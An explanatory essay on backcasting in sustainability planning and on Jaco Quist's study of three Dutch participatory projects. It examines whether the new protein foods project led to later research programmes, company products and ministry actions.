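# Long-term evidence on whether backcasting studies changed decisions

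## What backcasting is and how a study could change a decision

Backcasting is a planning method in which a group describes a future it wants, called the vision, and works backward to what somebody would have to do now to help bring it about. The vision is usually set some decades ahead. Researchers, governments and companies have used the method mostly for sustainability problems, such as energy supply, transport, food and water. Backcasting is meant to change what people do, so it is useful to know whether anyone made different decisions afterward. Few researchers had followed projects for more than about three years after they ended when Jaco Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, traced three Dutch projects for up to ten years.

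*Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) sorts approaches to studying the future by what their users want to find out. Forecasters want to know what will happen, and typically extend trends or model causes. People who write exploratory scenarios want to know what can happen, so they describe several very different futures and test an organisation's plans against each. Backcasters want to know how to reach a particular goal. The paper further restricts the term to goals that present trends lead away from and that require structural change, so a goal that ordinary planning can reach doesn't need a backcast.

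Lecture slides from TU Delft (2007) describe a real Dutch project's vision that in 2040, new protein foods from non-animal sources replace 40% of meat. Suppose a group took up that target in 2026 and worked backward from it. The steps and dates that follow are invented. To supply that much food in 2040, companies need the factories running by about 2037, so they must commit the money by 2033. They won't commit it without a record of sales, so many people must already be eating these foods regularly by 2030. Canteens are one place to form the habit, and they buy on contracts that run for years. A ministry whose catering contract comes up for renewal in 2026 therefore has to decide whether the new contract should require such dishes.

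A forecaster or a team writing exploratory scenarios on the same subject would have little reason to look at the contract. The forecaster would extend the sales curve of meat substitutes and might arrive at 8% in 2040. The scenario team might describe one 2040 with very cheap meat and another after repeated livestock epidemics, and ask how the ministry's canteens would cope in each.

The example also shows where a backcast is weak. Each "must" in it is open to dispute, and it describes only one of several possible paths, since a heavy tax on meat might also achieve the same 40%. Quist says that the backward step, which gives the approach its name, is its least developed part.

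### From energy policy to workshops

*Integrated Backcasting*, by Wilson, Tansey and Leroy, traces backcasting to energy studies made after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Planners at the time projected fast-growing demand from past trends and expected to meet it with large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, objected that future demand depends mainly on current policy decisions. He thought it would be more useful to describe a desirable energy system and assess how a country could get to it, which he called "backwards-looking analysis". The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method backcasting in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which proposed setting policy goals first and then determining how to meet them.

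Robinson's six-step procedure centred on a model of the economy in the final year, from which the analyst derived a matching scenario of energy demand. He wanted to compare energy futures by their feasibility and their implications for society, politics and the environment, not to produce a blueprint. The analysis was intended for policy-makers and could influence a decision only through its quality.

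Robinson (1990) then widened the subject matter in *Futures under glass*, proposing backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead and applying it to national problems of environment and development. In Sweden, where interest was strong, Dreborg argued in 1996 that the method suits complex, persistent problems when the dominant trend contributes to them, markets do not deal with the side-effects, and there is enough time for radical alternatives to mature. He added that people's sense of what is reasonable can be a major obstacle to change. If he was right, giving policy-makers a good analysis might not be enough, and someone would also have to try to change what the people involved believed was possible.

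Participatory backcasting, which began in the Netherlands in the early 1990s, took up that task. Its organisers brought in companies, officials, researchers and interest groups, partly for their knowledge and partly to win their commitment. The first large Dutch effort, the Sustainable Technology Development programme, started in January 1993 with the support of five ministries. It looked for technologies that could meet human needs with about twenty times the environmental efficiency. Philip Vergragt, one of the initiators of the Dutch approach, wrote with a colleague in 1998 that "future visions alone are not enough" and that a backcast implies an operational plan for the present. Related versions appeared in Sweden, where The Natural Step method involved employees of firms such as Ikea, and in Canada, where Robinson let residents of a river basin build and revise their own futures on a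 computer model.

This shift made evaluation more important. An energy analyst in 1982 could be content with a sound comparison of options, but an organiser who justifies taking months of other people's time by saying the results may be implemented has made a claim that someone can check later.

The older kinds of study continued alongside the newer ones. Kishita and colleagues found 753 papers from 1973 to 2022 in one database with "backcasting" in their title, abstract or keywords, with the strongest growth since the early 2000s. The work is scattered, with only 21% of it in the six main journals. The count includes papers on method, and several papers may describe the same project. It doesn't measure how many projects had any effect.

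### From a workshop to a decision

The framework Quist built for his study amounts to a chain of five steps by which a few days of discussion could affect a decision such as a ministry's catering contract.

A study's influence on a decision begins when a participant comes to define the problem or the solution differently, which goes deeper than learning new facts. Quist, following earlier work on innovation, calls this higher-order learning. A catering manager who thought of meat substitutes as food for vegetarians might start to consider them when deciding what the canteen buys for everybody. Next, several people have to arrive at views they can act on together. They may come to agree, which is joint learning, or only find that their aims no longer conflict, which is congruent learning. For example, a ministry may want lower emissions and a food company may want a new market, and neither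 needs to adopt the other's reasons.

After that, somebody has to find money and staff. Quist treats every later activity as a small network of the people who carry it out, the work they do and the resources they have mobilised. Once the people and resources are in place, the activity can start, whether it is a research programme, a trial in three canteens or a new product. The last step is a change in rules or budgets, after which the new practice no longer depends on the enthusiasm of those who began it. At every stage, the vision gives people a direction and some idea of what to do next, and it can attract newcomers who never attended a workshop.

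Any link in the chain can fail. In one of Quist's cases, a project on household food, individual participants revised their views, but funders turned down the proposals for further work and the networks behind them fell apart. Steps can also be skipped or happen out of order. Ministries and companies sometimes put in money before any workshop takes place, and a minister could in principle act on a report without having learned anything alongside others. In Quist's diagram, a broad arrow joins the study to later developments, and he acknowledges that the arrow "hides" how those developments grew out of the study. The framework shows evaluators where to look, but it does not explain why some groups get from agreement to action.

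Four terms describe what an evaluator may find there. *Follow-up* is later activity that continues a study directly and involves some of the same people or organisations. The Dutch project on protein foods ended in 1996, and a research programme called Profetas took up the same subject in late 1999, with the former project manager chairing its programme committee. *Spin-off* is later activity that uses only part of the study, such as an idea or a method. Another Dutch project worked out how farming could share land with nature, recreation and water management, using the area around the town of Winterswijk as its test region. Groups in other regions then borrowed the concept and the way of working to draw up their own visions. The difference between follow-up and spin-off is one of degree.

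A *niche* is a small protected area of activity in which a new practice develops without yet displacing the dominant one. One example is the fields near Winterswijk where individual farmers tried out combined uses within a funded programme. *Institutionalisation* happens when a practice becomes part of rules, plans, budgets or routines, as when planners wrote the principles of shared land use into a regional spatial plan for parts of the Winterswijk area. Quist uses the word more loosely to include a successful product launch, which is generous because a company can withdraw a product the following year.

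### What counts as a changed decision

In the canteen example, an evaluator in 2031 might find that the contract signed in 2026 requires the new dishes and that a covering note mentions the backcasting study. At least three sequences of events could have led to these documents.

- **A decision that nobody would otherwise have taken.** No one at the ministry had thought of using the contract this way, and without the study officials would have renewed the old terms.
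- **A decision taken sooner or in another form.** Officials already meant to add the requirement at the next renewal, in 2030. Because of the study they did it four years earlier, or they replaced a vague wish with a fixed share of the menu.
- **A decision that merely cites the study.** Officials had drafted the clause before the first workshop and added the reference because it lent support.

Only the first two are effects of the study, and the paperwork may look the same in all three cases. Attribution means telling them apart by working out how much of a later event would not have happened without the study.

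Profetas grew out of a 1995 decision by the board of NWO, the Dutch research council, to set up a multidisciplinary programme on an environmental issue that was yet to be chosen. A small group of scientists, including the chair of the Sustainable Technology Development programme, suggested building on that programme's first results, which included the protein foods project. Probably, then, the council would have funded environmental research anyway, and the project helped determine which research. Crediting backcasting with the whole programme would overstate its effect, but the council's earlier decision doesn't mean it had none.

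Later work can also resemble a study's subject without resulting from the study. An earlier evaluation had suggested that new protein foods were a research theme at a leading Dutch food institute. Quist found work there on protein structure that was relevant to such foods, but it was not due to the project.

None of this is visible on the day a study ends. Kishita and colleagues distinguish the content a project produces (visions, pathways, models), what participants learn or commit themselves to, and outcomes such as changed decisions and further activities. A published report is content, and is evidence that the authors finished their work and recommended something. Participants' satisfaction with a workshop is at best weak evidence of learning, because after two pleasant days together they are describing their intentions and have not yet gone back to a budget meeting with colleagues who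 weren't there.

An evaluator therefore has to wait, sometimes for years. The research councils approved Profetas only in early 1999, so an evaluator in 1998 would have found proposals still under review and might reasonably have concluded that the work had led to nothing. But the longer the wait, the more other causes can affect the outcome. Companies in the Dutch protein work changed owners or strategy, and from 2003 a supermarket price war pushed meat prices so low that substitutes could hardly compete. Around Winterswijk, the province, the water board and the water company all adjusted their practices, but Quist judged that in most cases several other activities had contributed besides the backcasting project. Participants' memories also become harder to rely on, because people may have changed jobs by then and, knowing the outcome, can easily believe that the workshop led directly to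 whatever succeeded.

Waiting until the target year to see whether the vision has come true would not help either. Quist did not attempt that test, which he thought possible only after 30 to 50 years, and he notes that visions never come about exactly as planned. A country could reach 40% in 2040 because meat became expensive, without help from any study, or it could stop at 15% even though a study had changed a dozen decisions. Researchers would have much better evidence if they made a dated record, before the first workshop, of what each participating organisation already intended to do.

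## How the ten-year study of Dutch projects was designed

Participatory backcasting came to the Netherlands through the Sustainable Technology Development programme, which included two of the three projects that Quist followed. The programme began with staff at the Dutch environment ministry who, in the early 1990s, were worried about the very long term. Its target of a twentyfold improvement is based on the formula I = P × A × T, where I is total environmental impact, P is population, A is wealth per person, and T is the impact of producing and using one unit of that wealth. If the world's population doubles over about fifty years, average wealth grows fivefold, and total impact has to halve, then P × A grows tenfold and T must fall to a twentieth of its starting value. Existing Dutch policies could deliver a two- to fivefold improvement within 5 to 15 years, and no policy dealt with the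 rest.

The twentyfold goal was less precise than it looks. Researchers disagreed about which factor was needed and how to measure it, and Leo Jansen, the programme's first director, told Quist that it was partly a metaphor for the size of the change.

Five ministries backed the programme, which had a small office outside government and commissioned most of its research from other organisations. Senior people at the ministries and some leading companies approved the main premises, including the twentyfold goal and the forty-year horizon, before any project started. The programme ran twelve backcasting projects from 1993 to 1997 and four more from 1998 to 2001. The subjects included hydrogen fuel cells for vehicles, underground freight transport in cities, and laundry.

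The programme's organisers wanted the projects to lead to action, and they built this into the seven-step procedure. In the first three steps, a group defines the problem, develops a vision and works backward from it. In the next two, the group looks for bottlenecks, chooses among options and draws up a plan. In the sixth, the participants agree to cooperate, so a project that produced an excellent report but found no partners had stopped at step five. In the last step, the participants carry out the research agenda.

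Early verdicts on the programme were favourable but offer little evidence about its effects. TAB, the technology assessment office of the German parliament, compared how several countries built sustainability into their research policy and singled out the Dutch programme's approach as meeting its criteria. In a book from 2000, Jansen and four co-authors called the programme fairly successful at finding alternatives and setting up research agendas, and reported that many projects, though not all, had led to further activity. One of the co-authors, Vergragt, had helped introduce the approach.

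### What earlier evaluators could see

Coenen came closest to studying lasting effects. In 2000 he reported what the programme's projects had led to three years after they ended, and found large differences between them. Three years is long enough to show whether anyone had picked up a project's agenda, but not whether a newly funded research programme would produce anything or whether a company would keep selling a new product.

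Loeber (2004), in *Practical wisdom in Risk Society*, studied one case, the protein foods project, in much more depth. She examined how the participants worked together, what they learned, and how far that learning led to further activity in the short term. She carried out her original evaluation from October to December 1996, only months after the project team had disbanded and before the successor programme, Profetas, existed. She could describe changes of mind while people still remembered them well, which nobody could have done properly in 2004, but it was too early to know which of those changes would matter.

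The third evaluation concerned a different project, Climate Options for the Long Term (COOL), which ran from January 1999 to May 2001. Van de Kerkhof (2006) describes its Dutch part in *A dialogue approach to enhance learning for sustainability*, drawing on her 2004 thesis. After interviewing about a hundred people, the organisers formed four groups, one each for industry and energy, farming and food, housing, and transport. Each group wrote two descriptions of its sector in 2050, both assuming that greenhouse gas emissions had fallen by 80% from their 1990 level. Sub-groups of four to six people then took one option at a time, such as wind energy or underground carbon dioxide storage, and spent up to two hours reasoning backward about it. They listed the obstacles, picked the most important one, and worked out who would have to act on it in the short term.

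Van de Kerkhof distinguishes first-order learning, where someone changes their attitude to a particular option, from second-order learning, where they change their core beliefs about the problem. The second kind is close to what Quist calls higher-order learning. Van de Kerkhof judged the method by how well it helped participants explore conflicting arguments, and concluded that they gained a better understanding of how a broad range of climate options could be put into practice. All participants had first agreed to explore the 80% reduction as a working hypothesis, so the result is weak evidence about people who would have rejected that premise.

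The project's official evaluation had the same limit in time. Hisschemöller and Mol (2002), in *Evaluating the COOL Dialogues*, list what the evaluators collected: a short questionnaire for participants at each meeting, a report by the project team afterwards, the chair's impressions, and notes from the team's own discussions. A diagram in their framework also includes how people use the results of a dialogue and the effects of that use, but a questionnaire completed at a meeting can't measure these later stages.

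### How Quist chose three cases

Quist mainly wanted to know which factors determine the impact of participatory backcasting after five to ten years, and how organisers should use the method to explore and shape large changes toward sustainability. He calls the projects "backcasting experiments" in the everyday sense of trying something out. None had a control group, and nobody assigned ministries or companies at random to take part.

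He found about 25 candidates in the Netherlands, in four clusters: the government programme, a European project on sustainable households with a related study of industrial paint, the COOL dialogues, and two research programmes at DLO, a large agricultural research organisation. To get onto the list, a project had to use backcasting explicitly, develop visions, and involve at least three of four domains (research, business, government and the public). Several sources of information had to be available, and the organisers had to have finished the project as planned. This last rule is practical, but it excludes projects that collapsed halfway, so the listed projects were probably more successful than Dutch backcasting projects as a whole.

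Projects also had to have ended at least five years before the fieldwork, and the final set had to differ in how much activity had followed them. Quist wanted at least two cases with substantial later activity, because his main interest was how such activity grows out of a project, and one case with little, because it might reveal obstacles. He then restricted himself to food and farming, the only subject that all four clusters had dealt with. Related cases share actors and outside events, so learning about one would help him understand another, but the cases were less independent. The COOL dialogues and the DLO programmes had ended too recently, which left the projects on protein foods (1993 to 1996), shared land use (1994 to 1997) and household food (1998 to 2000).

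These rules suit a study of how effects come about, but the study can't be used to estimate how often they do, because two of the three cases were chosen because they had done well. Reporting that "two out of three" Dutch projects had lasting effects therefore misreads the design. Quist's overview of the candidates grades later activity from a minus to three pluses, and only protein foods and shared land use have an unqualified top grade. Nine of the 19 lines in the overview have a question mark.

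### Two phases and their indicators

The framework has one phase for the project itself, which lasts one to three years, and one for the situation five to ten years after it ends. Quist divided the first phase into four blocks and the second into three, and gave each block a set of indicators, 36 in all. Most indicators are assessed by describing in words whether, or to what extent, something is present.

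| Phase | Block | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Participation | How many of the four domains took part; how much time people spent; whether they gave money, expertise or other support; how much they influenced the content and the process |
| Project | Vision | Guidance, orientation and competing visions |
| Project | Learning | New views of the problem and its solutions; new priorities or approaches; views that several participants share or can reconcile |
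| Project | Settings | How the organisers applied the method and managed the work; their main goal; support from top management; a vision champion |
| Five to ten years later | Networks | Activities, the actors who carry them out, and the resources they have mobilised |
| Five to ten years later | Vision | Guidance, orientation and competing visions, as before |
| Five to ten years later | Institutionalisation | Changes in rules and institutions; resistance from those who defend the existing ones |

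The terms in the vision rows come from German research on how shared images steered the development of technologies such as the diesel engine and the typewriter. Guidance is the vision's influence on the direction people take, and orientation is its influence on what they do. To assess guidance, an evaluator looks for a picture that participants share, for specialists and organisations falling into line with it, and for rules that would apply in the imagined future but don't exist yet, such as a requirement that public canteens serve mostly plant protein. The signs of orientation are new thinking within the relevant disciplines, people and money attracted by the vision, and participants coordinating their daily work without central instructions. The vision also has rivals, usually including the dominant one that established companies and their allies support.

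In the settings row, support from top management means what Quist calls institutional protection, which is backing from the top of ministries or companies that gives a project room to work. A vision champion is a person who keeps promoting the vision and finds allies and money for it.

For the networks, Quist adapted a theory of industrial cooperation by the Swedish researcher Håkan Håkansson, which normally starts from a company and maps its suppliers and customers. Quist starts instead from an activity, such as a research programme or a product launch, so he can treat a provincial plan and a company's laboratory project in the same way. However, he can record an effect only if it takes the form of an activity or a changed rule. He would find no network if, for example, a company quietly dropped plans for a new meat factory because its director had sat through the workshops.

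Quist looked for later activities in each of the four domains. The public domain covers interest groups and the general press, while a trade journal falls under its readers' domain. He also made a checklist of six kinds of outside influence: crises, changes in markets, technical breakthroughs, the arrival or departure of major players, new practices in established organisations, and developments abroad. He counted an outside event only if it helped or hindered the later activities.

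### Coding one later activity

Profetas, for example, belongs in the research domain and counts as follow-up to the protein foods project. The activity is the research programme itself. The actors include the research councils that funded it, the scientists who did the work, and two members of the programme committee: Hans Linsen, who chaired it, and Jansen. The main resources are the councils' money and the time of the researchers and committee members.

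The vision is harder to code. The programme's full name, Protein Foods, Environment, Technology and Society, suggests that it involved several disciplines, but an evaluator would have to ask the scientists whether they were working toward a shared picture of a diet with less meat or pursuing separate questions under a common label. To assess orientation, the evaluator would check whether the vision had attracted people and funds from outside the original group.

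The start of the Profetas research programme would not count as institutionalisation on its own, because a programme with an end date doesn't change a rule. It would count if a research council later made protein foods a permanent part of its budget. The Dutch research council's earlier decision to fund environmental research of some kind does belong on the checklist of outside influences. That decision fits best under new practices in established organisations, though another evaluator might reasonably put it elsewhere.

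The finished record describes Profetas and its connection to the earlier project, but it does not quantify how much of Profetas would have happened without that project. Quist relied on documents and on what people told him to judge that.

### Interviews, documents and the length of the interval

An appendix to the thesis lists 30 interviews, held between November 2004 and December 2005. Twelve were about protein foods, eight about household food and ten about shared land use. Quist chose people who had been central to a project or to later activities, and added some experts with a wider view of the field. He also used internal documents, reports, scientific papers and websites, and got information from 26 other people. Some material came from his earlier work on all three projects.

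The interview evidence is uneven. On protein foods, he spoke to people from Unilever, the biotechnology company DSM, universities, research funders and the Dutch vegetarian society. He had only shorter contacts with officials at the agriculture and environment ministries, although both ministries mattered to the subject. Five of the eight interviews on household food are listed as telephone calls and one as written correspondence.

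Quist interviewed people using a checklist of topics, which he published. He asked how they had been involved, what they and their organisations had learned, and which later activities continued the project or drew heavily on it. He asked about each activity's history, main actors and resources, and about helpful and harmful outside events. The checklist has no question about what the organisation would have done without the project. He may well have asked this anyway, since the interviews were only partly structured. But connections are easy to find when an interview starts with a project and moves on to its consequences. A harder test would have been to start with, say, all Dutch research on meat substitutes in 2004 and ask each group where its idea came from.

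The time between the end of a project and its interviews also varied. Interviews on protein foods took place a little over eight years after the project team disbanded, and those on shared land use about eight years after that project ended. The household food project finished in 2000, and most of its interviews took place in the spring of 2005, about five years later. Quist's abstract gives seven to ten years for the whole study, which doesn't fit this project. The shorter interval puts the household project at some disadvantage in the comparison, but probably not a decisive one, because the protein foods project's successor programme was approved within three years.

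### Fourteen propositions

Before turning to the cases, Quist wrote down fourteen propositions stating what he expected to find, each about a feature of the project phase. He called them propositions because he thought "hypotheses" would suggest a more mature theory than he had. He wrote no propositions about outside influences, which he considered too varied and too poorly understood, and only explored them with the checklist.

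Five propositions concern participation. Later activity should increase when participants have more influence on a project's content, when they have more influence on its process, and when they contribute in more ways than by attending. The other two propositions describe indirect effects through learning. A wider mix of participants and more time spent by them should each produce more higher-order learning. Two further propositions concern learning itself. More higher-order learning should lead to more later activity, and so should more joint or congruent learning, because an idea that several organisations can accept is more likely to be carried out.

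Four of the propositions concern visions. One is that visions offering stronger guidance and orientation lead to more later activity. Another is that projects with several visions lead to less activity than projects with one, since money and attention are spread more thinly and participants may split into camps. The last two are deliberate opposites: that activity is greater when the vision stays stable over the years, because people know what they are working toward, and that it is greater when the vision stays flexible, because newcomers can adapt it to their own aims. Quist thought it unlikely that both would be confirmed.

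The final three are about settings. Institutional protection and a vision champion should both help. A project should also lead to more when it is closer to Quist's own five-step version of the method: analysing the problem, developing a vision, working backward from it, setting an agenda, and getting that agenda adopted.

Three cases can show whether a proposition is plausible, but they can't separate fourteen possible causes. Any feature that the two productive projects shared and the household project lacked will look like a reason for the difference. The choice of cases makes this worse. Both productive projects came from the same government programme, which had five ministries behind it and a procedure that ended in implementation, while the household project was part of a European research project with different backers. The government programme's sustainable office project, which Quist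 marked in his overview with a plain minus for later activity, could have helped as a fourth case, but it had nothing to do with food.

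## The new protein foods project and its effects, 1993 to 2026

The protein foods project started from a solution proposed in the June 1992 plan for the Sustainable Technology Development programme. This was a meat-like product, perhaps grown from animal tissue in a laboratory, that would please consumers as much as good meat and do far less environmental damage. Dutch livestock farming was polluting soil and water with manure and using a great deal of energy and land, but nobody in Dutch food research had meat substitutes on the agenda. Unilever, the food multinational, had been wary of the subject since its involvement in a failed attempt to sell soy-based products in the late 1960s. Even so, a small but growing range of substitutes was reaching supermarkets in the early 1990s, helped more by concern about animal welfare and livestock disease than about the environment. The market was growing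 before the project began, so the project can't be credited with all later sales.

The agriculture ministry agreed to lead, encouraged by the National Council for Agricultural Research, an advisory body of prominent people from research and industry. One group within the council firmly opposed any work on alternatives to meat and wanted to make livestock farming more economical instead. The council accepted the subject only after long discussion and a change of name from "alternative protein sources" to the more neutral "Novel Protein Foods".

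In early 1993, programme director Jansen and a senior member of the council's staff held five interviews with research managers at Unilever and the biotechnology company Gist-brocades, scientists at public institutes, and Hans Linsen, a council member who had once directed Unilever's research in the Netherlands. The group met in April and backed a feasibility study by the consultancy Arthur D. Little. According to Quist, these first interviewees had considerable influence on the project, and the study's plan resembled a company's research and development programme. The economic affairs ministry had made its own contribution conditional on industry funding. Gist-brocades soon agreed to pay part of the cost, and Unilever followed after more persuasion.

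### Fifteen technologies, seven foods and a 40% share

The consultants listed fifteen categories of technology. Some already existed, such as textured vegetable protein, while others were still far off, such as building proteins from scratch in a laboratory. They proposed a two-year project costing 3 to 3.5 million guilders (about €1.4 to €1.6 million). Linsen managed the project, which began in June 1994 with nine research groups and money from three ministries.

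The technologists and their colleagues compared options on paper, without making any food, and used pork as the reference. They first discarded tissue culture and laboratory synthesis, which were immature and needed too much energy. This ruled out laboratory-grown meat, an idea that had helped to launch the project. They then discarded seaweed. The technologists defined 18 options from moulds, single-celled organisms and plants, and the project kept seven. These used peas, lucerne, lupine, the bacterium *Spirulina* and the mould *Fusarium* to make ingredients that were fibrous, fermented or like minced meat. The researchers estimated that the seven foods would burden the environment 10 to 30 times less than pork.

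The vision's best-known target was for the new foods to replace nearly 40% of Dutch meat consumption by 2035, with 5% by 2005. It came from a trend analysis in 1995. The analysts expected sausages, minced meat and the meat in prepared meals to grow from 45% to 75% of the market over forty years, while steaks and similar cuts shrank from 55% to 25%. If the new foods became as good as meat, they might take half of the first category, or 37.5% of the market, and nothing from the second. Quist (2007), in the lecture *Backcasting for sustainable futures and system innovations*, moved the target to 2040, which was also the end date of the project's development plan. His thesis, defended a month earlier, gave 2035, which fits the forty-year calculation better.

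This backcast's central figure was largely a forecast of how the meat market would divide, combined with a guess about quality. Participants did not treat it as a commitment. Most accepted that the new foods would become much more important and thought 5% would be easy to reach, but there was little support for a figure of 40% unless the government gave exceptional help.

The backward reasoning came late. After a review in June 1995, the researchers supplied data for a path back from the vision, and Quist could not tell afterward how much of the resulting plan came from looking backward and how much from ordinary forward planning. The plan had seven groups of tasks:

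- informing the public
- training professionals
- consumer research and marketing
- fundamental research and organising supply chains
- product development
- reducing the environmental impact of crop growing
- regulation and social measures to help the new sector grow and the meat sector shrink

The project also held three meetings with outsiders, each lasting a day and a half. Consumer and environmental groups and the supermarket chain Albert Heijn attended, and the dairy cooperative Campina took part in the first meeting. Some participants wanted to discuss eating less meat, or restricting the meat sector directly. Loeber found that the project's fixed objectives ruled this out. The organisers were more interested in winning commitment than in using the participants' comments.

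Two people kept promoting new protein foods after the project team disbanded in August 1996. Linsen knew the food companies and their laboratories, and he stayed involved in talks about further research. Jansen worked among senior scientists and research funders. Quist counts both as vision champions and notes that they worked in different networks and partly at different stages. Quist had been a junior member of the project team, which gave him good access to the people involved but also some reason to view the results favorably.

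### The research programme Profetas

The clearest follow-up came from Jansen's network. After his group suggested building on the programme, the board of the Dutch research council (NWO) invited a research school in environmental science and another in food science to write a proposal about nutrition. Leading food researchers at Wageningen University, who were already working on the new protein foods, helped make the subject a high priority.

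The schools got approval in early 1999, after a preparatory study, workshops and several rounds of review. The money came from four sources. Two of the funders, the social science council and the technology foundation STW, had rules that did not match, so each financed its own half of the programme.

| Funder | Contribution in guilders |
|---|---|
| Central board of NWO | 1.1 million |
| Social science council and STW, together | about 1.1 million |
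| Ministry of Agriculture | 400,000 |
| Wageningen Centre for Food Sciences and five companies, together | 300,000 |

This adds up to about 3 million guilders, or €1.4 million. Profetas therefore had no more money than the project it continued, although it ran for five years, from late 1999 to October 2004. Research councils and the ministry paid about 90% of the cost.

The money supported 15 doctoral and postdoctoral projects, in which nearly 50 people took part. They asked whether a partial move from animal to plant protein in rich countries would be more sustainable, technically feasible and socially desirable. To make the work manageable, they concentrated on one crop, the green pea, and left out the moulds and microbes. They also dropped the 40% target and connected the subject to world food security, fresh water and energy.

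In their book on the results, Harry Aiking and colleagues suggested that Dutch consumers should ideally eat a third less protein, replace another third with plant protein, and get the rest from extensively produced meat. This brought eating less back into the discussion about ten years after the workshops had left it out. Quist points out that the proposal was the researchers' own synthesis, which nobody had negotiated with farmers or companies.

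Three of the five companies left the programme before it ended. Boekos, a meat producer that was also the main Dutch supplier of meat substitutes, had been a firm supporter until another food group took it over in 2001 and ended all its non-meat business. Cebeco, an agricultural cooperative, decided to give up food processing and in-house research, and sold its pea-processing subsidiary. Quest International, a flavour maker, sold its protein business to the Irish company Kerry Ingredients, which did not stay in the programme even though it was strong in wheat protein.

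Quist attributes all three departures to events outside Profetas, and the details support him. But the companies also had little money at stake. Together with the Wageningen centre, they contributed 300,000 guilders, an average of 50,000 each. The two that stayed, Unilever and DSM, did not find the work very useful. DSM's researchers considered the knowledge too fundamental for product development. Unilever had long experience with soy and no global supplier of pea protein, so it saw little value in peas. Linsen, Jansen and Aiking all told Quist that companies and other interested parties had been too little involved.

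By the time Profetas ended, some related research had moved from human food to animal feed. A Wageningen project on new proteins, part of a programme that ran from 2002 to 2006, turned to feed for farmed fish and veal calves because consumers were hard to persuade. Unilever's soy protein of the 1960s had also ended up in calf feed.

### Companies that took up the idea

DSM's interest in new protein foods came from Gist-brocades, a company it took over that had been one of the project's first sponsors. In 1997 it began developing an ingredient from mould protein with Boekos and the research institute TNO, and a government innovation programme paid most of the cost. The work continued without Boekos and reached product development with another food company. At the end of 2004, however, DSM postponed the launch because the supermarket price war had made meat cheap. The company had also begun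 to want quicker profits, and European rules on novel foods had already made the ingredient slower and more expensive to develop.

This is a fairly strong case of follow-up, since the same company later developed one of the types of protein the project had selected. But DSM might have developed it anyway, because foreign brands based on similar ideas were already selling well and the ingredient suited DSM's strategy of making high-value specialities.

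Boekos did more than any other company. It learned of the project in early 1996, worked with DSM and Profetas, and also developed its own products. It joined two proposals on kitchens and household appliances suited to the new foods, but funders rejected both. All of this stopped with the takeover. Avebe, a potato-starch cooperative that had helped pay for the project's last stage, tried for several years to extract protein from lucerne and grass, partly to have something to produce outside the potato season, but gave up in 2002.

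The catering company Sodexho tested substitutes in canteens with a wholesaler and Schouten Europe, a medium-sized producer. The companies concluded that the results justified further work. Quist writes only that the project's vision may have inspired these trials, and short-term goals were probably just as important to the companies.

The project had little influence on most small producers of vegetarian food. An expert on the sector told Quist that they did "their thing independent of NPF developments". Their market grew by 10 to 15% a year. The project's influence on Planet Green, a trading company founded in 1997, is less clear. Quist calls its founder an exception among the small producers, and his conclusions list the company as a spin-off. But he also includes it in a group of small firms that the project does not seem to have influenced much. The founder had seen an opening in the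 mid-1990s, when newspapers were writing about the project, but supermarkets were also widening their ranges then. The company got its products into most Dutch supermarkets but could not survive the price war alone, and another producer absorbed the brand in 2005.

Unilever told Quist that any meat substitute was four to seven years away. It later bought The Vegetarian Butcher, a Dutch brand of meat substitutes. After six years it put the brand up for sale because its chief executive wanted to concentrate on the biggest brands, according to RetailDetail's *Unilever se sépare aussi du Boucher Végétarien*. Unilever's sponsorship of the project in the 1990s is not evidence that the project influenced the purchase.

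### Was Valess an effect?

Campina launched Valess, a meat substitute made from milk, in February 2005 and spent €3 million on marketing it, more than on any earlier campaign. According to Just Food, the company hoped to reach Dutch people who wanted to eat less meat. FoodIngredientsFirst's *Campina to launch new meat replacer* reported that 59% of food retailers would stock it within days. In his lecture, Quist used Valess as his example of a product that came out of the project.

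The thesis is less consistent. Quist lists Valess as a spin-off among the activities related to the project, but also as a technical breakthrough among the outside factors. The list of outside factors is meant to check how much credit the project deserves, so it shouldn't include a product that is also counted as a spin-off, even if that product could have affected other companies' plans.

Some evidence suggests a connection. Campina had sent someone to the project's first consumer meeting in December 1994. Its researchers worked on the product for four years before the launch, so they probably started while Profetas was running. Van Boekel, a Wageningen researcher, believed Campina probably wanted to enter the market because of the knowledge Profetas had built up. However, he was describing another organisation's motives, and he had been part of the effort he was crediting.

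The product's origin is stronger evidence against the claim. An independent Dutch cook invented Valess and sold his patent to Campina, which had not funded Profetas. Quist looked for a link between the consumer meeting and the product but could not confirm one. Valess also falls outside the project's definition, because the vision was about protein from non-animal sources and Valess consists of milk protein with some egg. As a dairy company in a growing market, Campina had good reason to buy a patent for turning milk into a meat substitute.

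The project may have made Campina's managers slightly more alert to the opportunity, but they would probably have bought the patent anyway, so Valess shouldn't count as one of the project's products. The best-supported remaining commercial effects are the DSM ingredient, whose launch had been postponed, and the work at Boekos, which had stopped.

Valess lasted for years. World Food Innovations' *Valess®, a dairy-based meat substitute* records launches in Belgium in 2007 and Germany in 2009 and a wider range of products. The Swiss retailer Migros later dropped its two Valess products because fewer people were buying them, according to a reply to a customer on its forum, Migipedia. In the Netherlands, the public health institute, RIVM, deleted an uncooked Valess schnitzel from its national food composition table, according to its *Verwijderde codes sinds NEVO-online 2019* (2023). RIVM may delete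 an entry because its data are out of date, so the deletion doesn't prove that sales had ended. It is unclear whether Dutch shops still sold Valess in 2026.

### Two ministries

The environment ministry liked the subject but could not use the results. Its officials dealt with products already in shops and with groups that wanted quick action, and they found the project's findings too academic and elaborate for policy. They recast the vision as a short-term question of whether and how the ministry could encourage people to buy existing meat substitutes.

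A 1999 study for the ministry recommended addressing demand, the poor image of substitutes, and environmentalists' objections to genetically modified soy. Officials then helped producers such as Boekos, organised a dialogue about genetic modification, and put substitutes on the agenda of the ministry's food consultations. They also funded public events, including a national day of vegetarian food in September 2004, though the sums were modest compared with the research budgets. The influence is easier to trace here than with Valess, because the officials had been in regular contact with the programme and knew what they were adapting.

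Loeber traced another small effect to the consumer meetings. One environmental organisation that attended started paying more attention to meat substitutes in its campaigns. It later became part of Milieu Centraal, a public information service that was still advising consumers about substitutes when Quist did his research.

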